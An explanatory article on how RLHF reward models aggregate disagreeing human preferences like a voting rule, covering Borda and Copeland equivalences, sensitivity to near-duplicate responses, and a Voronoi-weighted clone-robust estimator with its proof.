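# Combining clone-robustness with other desirable properties when aggregating human preferences to train language models

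## Reward learning as a vote, and what a clone is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its responses. People compare responses in pairs, a statistical fit turns their comparisons into a score, or reward, for each response, and further training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring responses. Where people disagree, the fit still produces a single set of scores, which makes it a kind of voting rule with responses as candidates. Adding a near-copy of one candidate can change which candidate wins, a defect also found in elections. The question is whether a method for learning rewards can ignore near-copies and still have other desirable properties, such as accuracy on limited data or respect for a unanimous preference.

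### From comparisons to a trained model

The process starts from a model that can already produce fluent text. Developers collect prompts, sample two or more responses to each, and ask annotators which response in each pair they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this pipeline and notes that developers who ask for rankings of several responses often convert the rankings into pairwise comparisons.

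The developers then fit a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that gives each response a number meant to say how much people like it. Fitting needs an assumption about how liking turns into choosing. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(x) is the reward of response x, then

P(x preferred to y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

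The chance that x is preferred depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal, 73 per cent when x's reward is higher by 1, and 95 per cent when it is higher by 3.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, write the standard estimator as the r that minimises

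−Σ p(x ≻ y) · log [ e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) ] + (λ/2) · Σ r(x)²

Here p(x ≻ y) is the share of comparisons between x and y that x won. The first sum runs over pairs of responses and is smallest when the Bradley-Terry probabilities are as close as possible to the observed shares. The second sum, with a positive weight λ, is the regularisation term, which keeps the rewards near zero. Without it, a response that won every comparison would have no finite optimal reward.

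In the last step, the developers train the language model to maximise the expected reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the old one. This penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. If nothing else limits the model, the optimal new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the reward for y.

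Small errors in the reward matter because of that exponent. Suppose the fitted reward is half a point higher for x than for y when the two should be equal. The model's odds of giving x rather than y then rise by a factor of about 1.65 if β = 1, and about 148 if β = 10.

### The fit as a voting rule

The Bradley-Terry fit assumes that one reward underlies everybody's choices. If x wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with y, the best-fitting reward gap for that pair alone, ignoring λ, is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every annotator mildly prefers x but sometimes chooses y, or seven annotators in ten firmly prefer x and the other three firmly prefer y. Estimation suits the first case, where the variation is noise. In the second case there is no common reward to estimate, so any number the fit produces is a decision about how much each view counts.

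Procaccia and colleagues treat the annotators as voters, the responses as candidates, the learning algorithm as the voting rule, and the fitted reward function as the outcome. They also allow a candidate to be a prompt together with its response, or the language model that wrote the response. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) uses the prompt together with its response, because the finished reward model has to score any response to any prompt.

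Dai and Fleisig also describe how RLHF differs from an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a handful, and nothing guarantees which annotators see which responses. An election also ends with one or a few winners, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has written yet. Theorems about elections therefore have to be restated for scores and very incomplete ballots, as the definition of a clone had to be.

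### Tideman's clones

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a school election. Tideman, then aged 12, was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. Without Charlotte on the ballot, Michelle would have won by 23 to 13 if all of Charlotte's voters had Michelle as their second choice.

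Tideman's definition goes by the order of candidates on the ballots. A group of two or more candidates, smaller than the whole field, is a set of clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two members of the group or level with any of them. Michelle and Charlotte are clones if each girl's voters put the other second, since Tideman's own voters then have both of them at the bottom, in whichever order. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes two things:

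- whether the winner comes from the set of clones;
- which outsider wins, if an outsider wins.

The definition allows the winning clone to change. For example, a rule can pick Michelle over Charlotte based on voters' opinions of the two.

Plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, fails this test because clones split the vote. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, give the 1934 Oregon governor's race as a real example. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. The ballots recorded only first choices, so nobody can check whether the two Republicans were clones in Tideman's strict sense, but the result fits the pattern he had in mind.

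Other rules err in the opposite direction and reward a camp for running several candidates. One is the Borda count, which gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot. Berker and colleagues call it "clone-positive", and the standard estimator is closely related to it.

### Near-copies in generated text

A language model produces clones without anyone trying, whereas in politics somebody has to arrange for a clone to stand. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer to a prompt, so a sample of responses will contain the same substantive answer several times, paraphrased, reordered or padded. The number of versions depends on how the developers sampled and filtered the responses, and is weak evidence of what people like.

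Procaccia and colleagues also worry that a developer whose method is sensitive to near-copies has to check every addition to a dataset against what is already there, and that anyone could tilt the reward by adding copies. It is much less clear how common the problem is in real training data. Their demonstration uses a synthetic dataset, and they warn that it does not show how often clones occur in practice. The harm also depends on how the annotators' preferences divide.

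Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) called a little earlier for making clone independence a goal for RLHF, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Independence of clones is the first traditional criterion they identify as relevant, though they do not want developers to import every idea in voting theory. Protection against people voting twice under false names, for instance, matters on the internet but is pointless in a faculty meeting where everyone raises a hand.

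They illustrate the problem with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52 per cent to 48, until someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its vote then splits 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins. They concede that restaurants are rarely clones, but argue that two chatbot responses may quite commonly be very close to each other. The paper offers no data on this, so its case rests on plausibility, and it proposes no remedy. It has still been influential. Procaccia and colleagues present their work as an elaboration of the point, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists clone effects among the faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

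Conitzer and colleagues also mention a looser notion of clones, in which two candidates are clones if they win and lose majority comparisons against the same other candidates. Applying either notion requires knowing how people compare each clone with every other candidate. RLHF data seldom include all these comparisons, so Procaccia and colleagues define clones by distance. Each response has a position in a space of features, for example its text embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts are close together. An exact clone has the same position as an existing response, while an approximate clone, such as a copy with an adjective swapped for a synonym, is close to it. They also assume that each annotator's reward changes only gradually with position, so each annotator gives neighbouring responses similar rewards.

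Two responses can be clones by ballot without being clones by distance, and vice versa. Suppose every annotator gives response a a reward of 10 and response b a reward of 0, while half of them give response c 11 and the other half give it −1. Nobody ranks c between a and b, so a and b are clones in Tideman's sense, even though everyone thinks a is far better. Conversely, a response and its near-copy are not clones in Tideman's sense if some annotator gives them rewards of 5.00 and 5.01 and gives a third response 5.005.

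Robustness to approximate clones requires that for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ and gives the new response a reward within δ of the original's. This protects every reward, whereas Tideman's criterion protects only the winner. An intermediate version applies to rules that return rankings. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) describes it as the condition that removing a clone should not change the order of the non-clones or the position of the highest-placed clone among them.

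Robustness to approximate clones is a weaker requirement than it seems, because it applies only when the shares in the dataset match the true shares in the population. When data is sparse, even a copy adds information about what people prefer. The standard estimator fails the requirement, but Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted estimator that meets it, in which a response counts for less if others are similar to it.

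### The several meanings of "consistency" and "efficiency"

Voting theorists and statisticians use these two words for unrelated concepts. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) uses four kinds of consistency, none of which is the statistical kind.

An estimator is statistically consistent if its estimate approaches the true quantity as data grow without limit. Procaccia and colleagues point out that the plain maximum-likelihood fit is consistent if all comparisons come from one Bradley-Terry model. When annotators differ, one must first define the true quantity.

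Reinforcement requires that if two groups of voters separately reach the same result, they also reach it together. If a reward model ranks x first when fit to data from annotators in Kenya, and also when fit to data from annotators in Brazil, it should rank x first when fit to the pooled data. Brandl and Brandt call this population-consistency and reserve "reinforcement" for a slightly stronger condition, under which the merged group must choose exactly the outcomes that both groups chose. The difference matters only when a rule can return several outcomes at once.

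A rule can be required to agree with majorities on the winner or on the whole ranking. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and a Condorcet-consistent rule picks that candidate whenever there is one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) defines pairwise majority consistency as the requirement that, if the head-to-head majorities fit together into one ordering, the rewards must reproduce that ordering.

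Dai and Fleisig offer a Condorcet condition for reward models that, despite its name, concerns average welfare, because it averages the annotators' margins instead of counting how many prefer each response. The result can differ from the majority's choice. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer x by one point and 40 per cent prefer y by three, the majority favours x but the average favours y by 0.6 points.

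"Efficiency" also has three meanings. Statistical efficiency means having the smallest possible error for a given amount of data. A fit that threw away half its comparisons could still be statistically consistent, but it would not be efficient. Pareto optimality, which some writers call Pareto efficiency and others unanimity, means that if everyone prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y. This definition does not involve the amount of data or the size of the error. Computational efficiency concerns the time and memory that a calculation takes.

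The remaining properties have less confusing names.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | If two voters swap ballots, the outcome stays the same. |
| Composition-consistency | The rule is independent of clones, and it chooses among the clones as it would if only they were running. |
| Strategyproofness | No voter can get a better result by misreporting a preference. |
| Proportional representation | A group's influence on the outcome matches its size. |
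| Low distortion | Average utility never falls far below the best achievable, whatever utilities lie behind the comparisons. |

A voting rule is neutral if it treats candidates alike whatever their names. In Tideman's wording, if two candidates trade places on every ballot, they also trade results. This is easy to satisfy when ballots are the only input. The weighted estimator also uses each response's location relative to the others, so if a crowded response and an isolated one trade places on every ballot, their rewards may not trade exactly. The rewards do trade if the two responses also swap locations.

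## Why the standard reward model counts duplicates

The standard estimator ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the dataset. If someone adds a copy of a response, wins and losses against that response count twice in every other response's average, so the ranking can change even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### From the Bradley-Terry loss to the Borda score

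We assume that, for a single prompt, the developers know the true share p(x ≻ y) for every pair of responses and can give each response any reward they like. Real reward models are neural networks, which cannot set each reward separately, and this causes other failures. The Bradley-Terry probability that x beats y is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = e^t / (1 + e^t).

When λ is positive, the loss has exactly one minimum, and its slope with respect to every reward is zero there. Each pair x and y contributes two terms, one for the comparisons that x won and one for those that y won. Together, their slope with respect to r(x) is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x ≻ y), the predicted share of wins minus the observed share. The regularisation term adds λ·r(x). Setting the total to zero gives

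Σ p(x ≻ y) = λ · r(x) + Σ σ(r(x) − r(y))

Both sums run over every response y in the dataset, including x itself, which ties with itself and so adds ½ to each side.

Call the left-hand side B(x). Dividing it by the number of responses gives x's Borda score, its average share of wins. The right-hand side is the value at t = r(x) of the function

f(t) = λ · t + Σ σ(t − r(y))

The function f is the same for every response because its sum always covers the whole dataset, and f(t) increases with t. Since B(x) = f(r(x)), one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher B. The unrestricted fit therefore ranks responses by Borda score.

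Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this theorem for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The argument above follows the proof by Halpern and colleagues, who trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem on synthetic data. They placed responses on a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response at position x was worth x. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth either 2x or nothing, with equal chances, depending on a variable hidden from the reward model. Average value rises along the whole line, but the Borda score drops by about half at 0.8, because responses beyond that point lose nearly all their comparisons half the time. The fitted rewards followed the Borda score closely and departed from average value.

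### Where the sampled responses enter

Each share p(x ≻ y) reflects annotators' opinions, but the sum covers whichever responses y the developers sampled. Halpern and colleagues make this explicit by defining the Borda score as the average of p(x ≻ y) over responses y drawn from D, the distribution that supplies candidates for comparison. Sampling an answer twice as often therefore has the same effect as copying it. If a language model writes one answer in many wordings, D puts more weight on that answer, and comparisons with it count for more in every response's score.

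Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score is also an average percentile. Each annotator ranks the responses in the dataset, and x's percentile for that annotator is the share of responses ranked below it, with ties counting half. Adding a copy of c therefore widens the gap between a and b for annotators who rank c between them. For everyone else, the copy falls above both or below both, so the number of responses between a and b stays the same.

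Procaccia and colleagues use three responses and three types of annotator to prove that the standard estimator is not robust to approximate clones. The annotators' rewards are:

| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 100 | ln 10 | 0 |
| b | ln 10 | 0 | ln 100 |
| c | 0 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

Each annotator chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A reward gap of ln 10 gives the preferred response a 91 per cent chance of being chosen, and a gap of ln 100 gives it a 99 per cent chance. Across the population, a beats b with probability 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.64, b beats c with probability 0.64, and c beats a with probability 0.55.

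| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Against a copy of c | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.91 |

The copy also scores 1.91. Response a leads before the copy is added, and b leads afterward. Adding the copy raises each response's score by its share of wins against c, and b beats c much more often than a does. Most of the shift comes from type 3 annotators, the only ones who place c between a and b.

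With the same win rates, a manipulator could make any of the three responses win. Without copies, a wins; one extra copy of c makes b win; and four extra copies of a make c win. The manipulator does not even need a whole extra copy of c, because b overtakes a once c makes up more than about 42 per cent of the comparison candidates, with a and b sharing the rest equally.

The changes in reward are small, but further training magnifies them. With very little regularisation, the fitted rewards of a and b are about 0.12 and 0 before the copy is added, and about 0.04 and 0.14 afterwards. At β = 10, training on the original rewards multiplies the language model's odds of giving a rather than b by about 3.3, while training on the new rewards divides those odds by about 2.7.

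*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a more extreme reversal in a synthetic experiment. The trained policy gave response R almost no probability when the only alternative was B, but nearly all the probability when a third response, G, was added.

### Why disagreement matters

The a, b, c example depends on annotators disagreeing. Suppose instead that all annotators share one Bradley-Terry model with rewards r*, that data are unlimited and that λ is zero. Then p(x ≻ y) equals σ(r*(x) − r*(y)) for every pair, so r* predicts the right share against each opponent separately. Adding a copy of c therefore adds the same number to both sides of the equation for B(x), and r* still solves it. The fit recovers r*, up to a constant, however many copies the dataset contains.

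When annotators disagree, usually no set of rewards predicts every share correctly, and the fit only makes the errors cancel in total. In the example without the copy, the fitted rewards predict that a beats b 53 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 64, and that a beats c 56 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 45. These two 11-point errors cancel. Once c appears twice, the overestimate counts twice, so a's reward has to fall relative to the others for the errors to cancel again.

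Regularisation causes a milder problem even when everyone agrees. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1 and λ is 0.1. The fitted gap is then 0.80, and it grows to 0.86 if someone copies the worse response, because the penalty shrinks the gap less when there are more comparisons. The order of the responses does not change.

Even when annotators disagree, copies cannot always reorder responses. Copies of a response y can lift b above a only if b beats y more often than a does. If a does at least as well as b against every response in the dataset, no number of copies can put b ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe one such population, in which annotators' utilities vary independently around the average, with the same distribution for every response. The fitted reward model then ranks responses by average utility, and copies cannot change that ranking.

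The problem can also arise without the circular majorities of the a, b, c example. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent of annotators prefer a to b, 60 per cent prefer a to c, and 90 per cent prefer b to c. The Borda totals are 1.7 for a, 1.8 for b and 1.0 for c, so b leads even though majorities prefer a to both b and c. Adding two copies of a would raise the totals to 2.7 for a and 2.6 for b, putting a in front.

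The disagreement can also come from differences in the instructions annotators receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They fitted models that give each response a range of scores instead of a single one, then measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between responses. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two together.

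The conflict is measurable, but these figures probably overstate it for the original dataset, where the prompt often reveals which criterion applies. The researchers removed that clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data according to the opposite criterion.

### Choosing from more than two responses

So far, annotators have compared two responses at a time. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that copies cause a different problem when annotators pick a favourite from a longer list. The extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which here means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available.

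Suppose people choose their favourite pet from a list, and half choose "dog" and half "cat". If we add "feline" to the list, the model predicts that a third will choose each answer. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split between the two synonyms.

The mistake can give the less popular kind of message a higher reward. Xu and colleagues consider a population in which 60 per cent of people like one kind of message, 40 per cent like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. Suppose every list contains two messages of the popular kind and one of the less popular kind. The duplicates here hurt their own kind by splitting its vote, as in a plurality election. Each gets 30 per cent of the choices, while the less popular message gets 40 per cent. The fitted reward for the less popular message is then higher than the reward for either of the others by ln(4/3),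 or about 0.29.

Xu and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the trained model can end up producing only the unpopular kind of message. This happens when, on lists containing both kinds, the popular kind's average share of the messages exceeds the share of people who prefer it, a condition that is easy to meet. Suppose the language model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time and each list has four messages. The popular kind then makes up an average of 66 per cent of the messages on mixed lists, so the support of 60 per cent of people is not enough to prevent this outcome. With lists of two, a mixed list always has one message of each kind, so any majority is enough.

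In this population, copies don't distort a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons, even though people disagree. The popular kind of message wins 60 per cent of comparisons with the unpopular kind, and messages of the same kind tie. A single Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) between the two kinds fits all these shares exactly, however many copies there are. Copies distort the fit only when the pattern of disagreement is more complex, like the one among a, b and c.

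The team also tested reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", they collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators and was told to prefer informative answers 70 per cent of the time and concise ones 30 per cent of the time. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test cases. The one trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did worse than chance and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

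The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, but simple arithmetic predicts the result. If one concise answer gets 30 per cent of the choices and three informative answers split the other 70 per cent equally, each informative answer gets about 23 per cent, so the model has to give the concise answer a higher reward. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have other flaws.

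Like the standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO) fails with lists of three or more but not with pairs. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Some other methods fail even with pairs. One is inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the variety of people's preferences and treats the logarithm of a message's probability as its reward. In the 60–40 population, it makes each popular message 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. With ten messages of each kind, the popular kind correctly gets 60 per cent of the total probability, but with ten popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, it gets 13 per cent. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since they can be worded in more ways.

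### Reducing labels to majority votes

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent training pipelines take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. A response preferred by 55 per cent of annotators then counts as the outright winner of that pair. The derivation of the Borda theorem still applies, but every share is now 1, 0 or, for a tie, ½. B(x) becomes the number of majority contests that x wins plus half the number that it ties, and ranking by this number is called the Copeland rule.

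The Copeland rule picks a response that beats every other by majority, because that response wins all its contests however many copies its rivals have. It therefore picks a in the example where b leads on Borda score although a beats both rivals by 60 per cent to 40.

Copies still matter when the majority preferences form a cycle. In the a, b, c example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so all three tie on 1.5 points. Adding an exact copy of c gives b another win. b then has 2.5 points, c and its copy have 2 each, and a stays on 1.5.

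Approximate copies can do more damage with the majority vote than without it. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators prefer the copy of c to the original. In the ordinary fit, this preference adds 0.01 to the copy's total. The majority vote turns it into a full win, which gives two almost identical responses clearly different rewards. The copy reaches 2.5 points and ties with b for first place, while c drops to 1.5 and ties with a for last.

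Developers get the Borda rule because they minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, but the same data would allow other rules. The Copeland rule, for example, needs only the pairwise shares, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Developers could therefore train a model to predict the shares and decide afterwards how to turn them into a ranking.

### How common near-copies are in real data

There is no known direct count of near-copies per prompt in a real preference dataset. Such a count would also have to include more than pairs of near-identical responses. Procaccia and colleagues note that in practice each response may appear in only one comparison, so what matters is how many responses of each kind the dataset contains.

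*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) provides some indirect evidence. It used text embeddings to measure the similarity between the winning and losing responses in four open datasets. HH-RLHF had many more similar pairs than the others. In the LMSYS dataset, similar pairs outnumbered dissimilar ones even though the responses came from a much wider range of models. But this analysis compares only the two responses within each pair, so it doesn't show how often the same answer recurs across the dataset. Two answers that disagree may also have similar embeddings because they share a topic.

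*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to rescore the pairs in several preference datasets. The rejected response scored higher than the chosen one in a noticeable share of cases. The paper suggests that some of the original choices may have been arbitrary or made between nearly identical texts. Real differences of opinion, or mistakes by the independent model, could also explain this.

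Standard cleaning would leave most near-copies in place. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on a large collection of public preference data, removed duplicates across all its sources, but it counted two records as duplicates only if the conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response all matched. This filter keeps paraphrases, as well as exact copies of a response that are paired with different responses.

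## Weighting each response by how distinct it is

Cleaning the data leaves paraphrases in place, so Procaccia and colleagues change the fitting method. Their weighted estimator multiplies each comparison by two weights, one for each response, and a response gets a small weight if others lie close to it. A group of near-copies then has about as much influence as a single response in the same place would.

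### The formal guarantee

Suppose somebody adds a response x′ within a distance ε of an existing response x. Robustness to approximate clones requires that, for a small enough ε, no existing reward changes by more than a chosen tolerance δ and x′ gets a reward within δ of x's. The required ε can depend on the dataset. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with a single ε for all datasets, but the 2025 proof doesn't establish this stronger version.

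A small change in rewards can still reorder two responses with almost equal rewards. If a leads b by less than 2δ, the guarantee allows b to overtake a when a copy is added. It does rule out the kind of jump that happens under the standard fit, where rewards change by a fixed amount however close the copy is to the original.

Approximate clones are harder to handle for voting rules that must name a winner, because a winner cannot change slightly, as a reward can. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, uses ballots to measure how close two candidates are to being clones, for example by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, three well-known rules that are immune to perfect clones are not immune to approximate ones, however small that share is.

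The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that rewards change smoothly with position, meaning that for some constant K, no annotator's rewards for two responses differ by more than K times the distance between them. If K is 10 and a copy is 0.01 away from the original, each annotator's rewards for the two differ by at most 0.1. The annotator's chance of choosing the copy over any third response is then within 2.5 percentage points of the chance for the original. Whether the assumption holds depends on the choice of distance, and it is unlikely to hold if the embedding puts a sentence close to its negation. Halpern and colleagues need only the slightly weaker assumption that the population's win rates change smoothly, even if individual annotators' rewards do not.

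The second assumption, that the win rates in the dataset equal those in the population, requires many comparisons for every pair. But when a dataset covers several prompts, annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so most pairs are never compared. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar results to hold in that case but do not prove it.

### Why merging copies is not enough

Exact copies take little work to handle. If two responses have the same embedding, developers can pool their comparisons and run the standard fit on the merged data. This achieves exact independence of clones, meaning that adding an identical response changes nothing. But a copy with one adjective swapped has a slightly different embedding, so it is not merged and gets full weight.

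Developers could instead merge all responses within some fixed distance of each other. Suppose x and y are merged, x beats some rival 60 per cent of the time, and y beats it 50 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the merged response wins 55 per cent. Adding a copy of x raises that to about 57 per cent, and bringing the copy closer to x does not shrink the rise. A shorter merging distance would help, but the definition covers every δ, and Procaccia and colleagues conclude that no such preprocessing can satisfy it. A cut-off also treats similar cases very differently, because a response just inside it joins an existing candidate while one just outside it counts as a new candidate.

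### Dividing up the space of responses

The weighted estimator has no cut-off and gives each response x in the dataset a weight w(x). Let S be the space of all possible responses, each positioned by its embedding. The weight w(x) is the probability that x is the response in the dataset nearest to a random point of S. Ties are split equally, so the weights add up to 1. The points of S that are closer to x than to any other response in the dataset form its Voronoi cell, and w(x) is the cell's share of the total volume.

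Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square. They then add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1). The table gives the responses' weights, then those for a closer copy and for an exact one.

| Response | No copy | Copy at (0.9, 1) | Copy at (0.99, 1) | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 | 0.371 | 0.375 |
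| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.1875 |
| The copy | – | 0.395 | 0.377 | 0.1875 |
| (1, 1) and the copy together | 0.375 | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.375 |

The last row matters most for robustness. The pair's joint weight exceeds the original 0.375 by 0.045 when the copy is 0.1 away, and by 0.005 when it is 0.01 away. The standard fit counts every response equally, so adding even an exact copy would raise the share from a third for the original response alone to a half for the pair.

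The weight is split very unevenly within the pair. The copy at (0.9, 1) lies between (1, 1) and most of the square, so it gets 94 per cent of their joint weight. Moving the copy to (0.99, 1) raises its share to more than 99 per cent, but if the two points coincide exactly, the split suddenly becomes equal.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to this because neighbouring responses can get completely different weights, a response can end up with almost no weight, and the weights jump when a near-copy becomes an exact copy.

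They also prove that some unevenness in the weights is hard to avoid. For example, suppose one response is far from a tight cluster of three near-copies. If the cluster counts as one response, it gets half the weight. When the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them a sixth. When two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two also count as one, so they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter, twice as much as either of the others, even though all three are still near-copies. A symmetric weighting therefore cannot always give near-copies similar weights if it keeps each cluster's total stable, which the robustness proof requires.

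### The weighted loss

With these weights, the estimator chooses the rewards r that minimise

−Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x ≻ y) · log [ e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) ] + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)²

Suppose ten exact copies replace response c, each with a tenth of its weight. The ten comparisons with a, each counting a tenth as much, add up to the single comparison they replace. The regularisation penalty is weighted for the same reason. Without those weights, each copy would have a tenth of the data but a full penalty, which would pull the scores of popular wordings towards zero.

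When the responses are spread evenly, all weights are equal, and the weighted and standard fits rank responses identically. Procaccia and colleagues say that the rewards also coincide, which is true if the standard fit's λ is m times the weighted fit's, where m is the number of responses. The total weight of the comparisons stays the same as the dataset grows, so the weighted fit also removes the milder problem in which copying a response weakens the penalty relative to the data.

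### Ranking by weighted win rate

As with the standard fit, the minimum is where the slope of the loss is zero for every reward. After dividing by w(x), this gives

Σ w(y) · p(x ≻ y) = λ · r(x) + Σ w(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y))

The left-hand side is x's weighted average win rate. By the same argument as in the proof of the Borda theorem, the weighted fit ranks responses by this average. The weight of x itself appears only in the terms that compare x with itself, and those two terms cancel, so the lopsided split between near-copies does little harm when the win rates are exact. The split matters when data is limited, because comparisons that involve a response with almost no weight barely affect the fit.

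In the a, b, c example, suppose each response starts with a weight of one third, and c then shares its third with an exact copy.

| Response | Standard average, no copy | Standard average, with copy | Weighted average, with or without copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Under the weighted fit, a stays ahead. How c and its copy divide their third makes no difference, since both have the same win rates.

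This does not make a the right answer, because the result depends on how much of S each response's cell covers. If c's cell covered half of S, and a and b had a quarter each, the weighted averages would be 0.51 for a and 0.53 for b, so b would lead even without copies. The weighted fit weights opponents by the space around them rather than by how often the developers sampled them. Copies no longer affect the result much, but the positions of the responses and the boundary of S do, and someone has to choose the embedding and the boundary.

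Procaccia and colleagues offer another interpretation that shows the same dependence. In their view, the ideal dataset would contain every response in S. The weighted loss has the form of the standard loss on that dataset, with the nearest observed response replacing each one that nobody has judged. It is therefore a kind of nearest-neighbour guess at the results of a complete survey, and it gives equal importance to equal volumes of S.

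### The proof in three steps

To compare the fits before and after x′ arrives, Procaccia and colleagues go through two artificial fits in between.

1. They change the weights. The dataset keeps its original responses, but x gets the joint weight that x and x′ will have, and every other response gets its new weight. In the square with the copy at (0.9, 1), the weights go from 0.375, 0.250 and 0.375 to 0.340, 0.240 and 0.420. For a given dataset, each weight moves by at most a constant times ε.
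2. They add the copy, but give it exactly the same win rates as x. The joint weight splits in two and nothing else happens. Both halves satisfy the same win-rate equation, so they get the same reward, and every other response's equation is the same as before. No reward changes.
3. They replace the copy's borrowed win rates with its real ones. By the smoothness assumption, none of these differs from the borrowed one by more than Kε/4.

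The first and third steps change the loss by an amount proportional to ε. Because of the penalty, moving the rewards away from the minimum raises the loss at least in proportion to the square of the distance moved. Two such losses that differ by about ε therefore have minima about √ε apart. By this argument, halving the permitted change in reward requires the copy to be four times as close.

The published proof has a gap in its third step. The steepness of the bowl depends on the smallest weight, and the proof uses the smallest weight before the copy is added. But the loss in that step uses the weights after the copy is added, and one of these can shrink towards zero as the copy gets closer to the original, like the weight of (1, 1) in the table. The bowl is then almost flat in one direction, so the bound of √ε does not follow.

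The theorem still holds because the win-rate equations directly limit how much the rewards can change. The response whose reward rises most in the third step has a lead over every other response that grows or stays the same, so the win rate the fit predicts for it cannot fall. Its win-rate equation then implies that λ times the rise in its reward is at most the rise in its actual weighted win rate, which is at most Kε/4. No reward can therefore rise by more than Kε/(4λ), and the same reasoning shows that none can fall by more than that.

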